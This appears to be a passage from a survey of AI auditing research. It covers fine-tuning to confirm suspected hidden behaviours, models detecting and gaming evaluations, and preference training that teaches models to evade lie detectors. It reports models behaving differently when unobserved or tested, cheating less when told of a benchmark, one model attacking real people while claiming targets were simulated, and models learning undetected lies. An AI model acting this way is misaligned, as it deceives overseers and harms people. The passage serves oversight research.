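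An auditor who already suspects a behaviour can check for it without finding a prompt that triggers it. Kane and colleagues do this with limited-parameter fine-tuning, which trains a small random fraction of a model's trainable weights, usually 3% to 25%, on blatant examples of the behaviour. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should need only a small change to do it everywhere, so the fine-tuning should take fewer weights or less training than it would for a model that has to learn the behaviour.

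A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour appears afterwards, from 0 to 100. The result is

R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is the score after training a fraction p of the weights, and e(1) is the score after training all of them. Scores of 20 and 50, for example, give an R of 0.4. This number means little alone, because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. The auditor has to compare it with the result for another model, or for other behaviours that the model does not seem to have.

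Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours, including sycophancy and leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from controls. After fine-tuning 5% of the weights, every model with a planted behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples showed only related behaviours. For the model biased against AI regulation, for instance, the example answers dismissed safety checks and urged the rapid release of advanced models.

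They also checked the method against the search behind *WeirdChat*, which had elicited false claims of having run code from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same search had failed to make the model lash out at the user in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two.

This agreement is encouraging, because searching for prompts and fine-tuning are very different methods. But the three behaviours also differ in ways other than whether the search found them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples of fabricated execution, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the others. Developers also commonly train assistants not to abuse users or give dangerous advice, which could make those behaviours slower to learn even in a model that has them. Dividing by the score after full training corrects for some of this, but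 perhaps not all.

R can also be misleading if the model shows the behaviour before any training. In a test on Google's Gemma 3 27B, R at 5% was 0.89 for expressing distress and 0.00 for answering English questions in Greek. But Gemma scored 15 for distress before training and only 39 after full training, so R would have been 15/39, or about 0.38, with no training at all. The score at 5% was 35, and counting only the gain gives

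(35 − 15) / (39 − 15) ≈ 0.83

so the conclusion still holds for Gemma.

Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a behaviour. The best fraction of weights to train also varies between behaviours, and if the auditor trains too many, models with and without the behaviour look alike. Most importantly, somebody has to name the behaviour and supply examples, so the method can confirm a suspected behaviour but not discover a new one. It also does not reveal which prompts trigger the behaviour. It is therefore most useful after a discovery method has identified a suspected behaviour.

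### Models that suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens researchers' usual assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

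A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem for auditors only if it changes what the model does. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed.

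A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the measured gap between the two models, from 23 points to 46. The result is tentative and comes from a single artificial task.

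Models can also behave worse in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. Auditors therefore cannot correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by assuming that suspicion always improves its behaviour.

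Researchers also can't ignore bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was unreal. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions being in a simulation.

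Auditors can check a model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested, but this check may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Prompts from real conversations may arouse less suspicion than invented scenarios, which is a reason to prefer them when searching for unknown behaviours.

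### Training on the signal

Developers can also make a check useless by training on it. If they reward a model for answers that a lie-detecting probe does not flag, the model may become honest, or it may learn to tell lies that the probe misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these happens. They trained a detector on a small set of labelled answers, then used it in labelling the data for preference training. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie earns on average

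2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one-third, so honesty yields a higher reward than random lying even with a poor detector. Lying yields a higher reward only if the model learns which lies the detector misses.

When the training method let models try out new answers, they could learn to evade the detector while lying in more than 85% of replies. They became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if the training kept them close enough to the model they started from. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers had less opportunity to find weaknesses in the detector, and lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

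In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a detector that caught 99% of lies. The rate of undetected lies after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. But a detector trained on examples from a different kind of task could flag too many truthful answers to be practical.

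Both teams could distinguish honesty from evasion because they knew which answers were lies. If developers trained a model on a direction found without labels, they would see only that its answers now scored well along that direction. To learn whether the model had become more honest, they would need a check that played no part in the training, such as questions whose answers they already knew.
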